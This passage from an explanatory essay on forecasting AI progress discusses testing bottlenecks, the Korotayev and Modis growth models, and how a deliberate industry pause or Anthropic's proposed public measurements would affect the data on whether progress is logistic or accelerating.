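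If AI produces hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, testing likewise becomes the bottleneck, and scientific discovery does not speed up in proportion. Businesses also need time to reorganize around a new technology, so the pace of AI research could double while economic growth remains ordinary for years.

How AI affects Korotayev's and Modis's forecasts depends on whether it goes on to produce major changes outside computing more and more often. Modis already counts AI as one milestone, but a single milestone, however large, cannot show whether the gap before the next one will be shorter or longer.

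### Choosing to slow down

People could also decide to slow AI before it reaches any limit. Hyperbolic population growth ended because millions of couples chose to have fewer children, but a few companies and governments could decide to slow AI.

Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, so they want the whole industry to pause and governments then to reach an international agreement. Anthropic has also called for slower development at the frontier. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how it divides its computing. These figures would also help test whether AI progress follows a logistic curve or accelerates without bound.

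A long pause across the industry would flatten the time horizon, the capabilities index and the count of notable systems, and the data would look much like what both Modis and Jin and colleagues predict. But a deliberate slowdown would not be evidence that AI was near a ceiling, and growth could resume when the pause ended.
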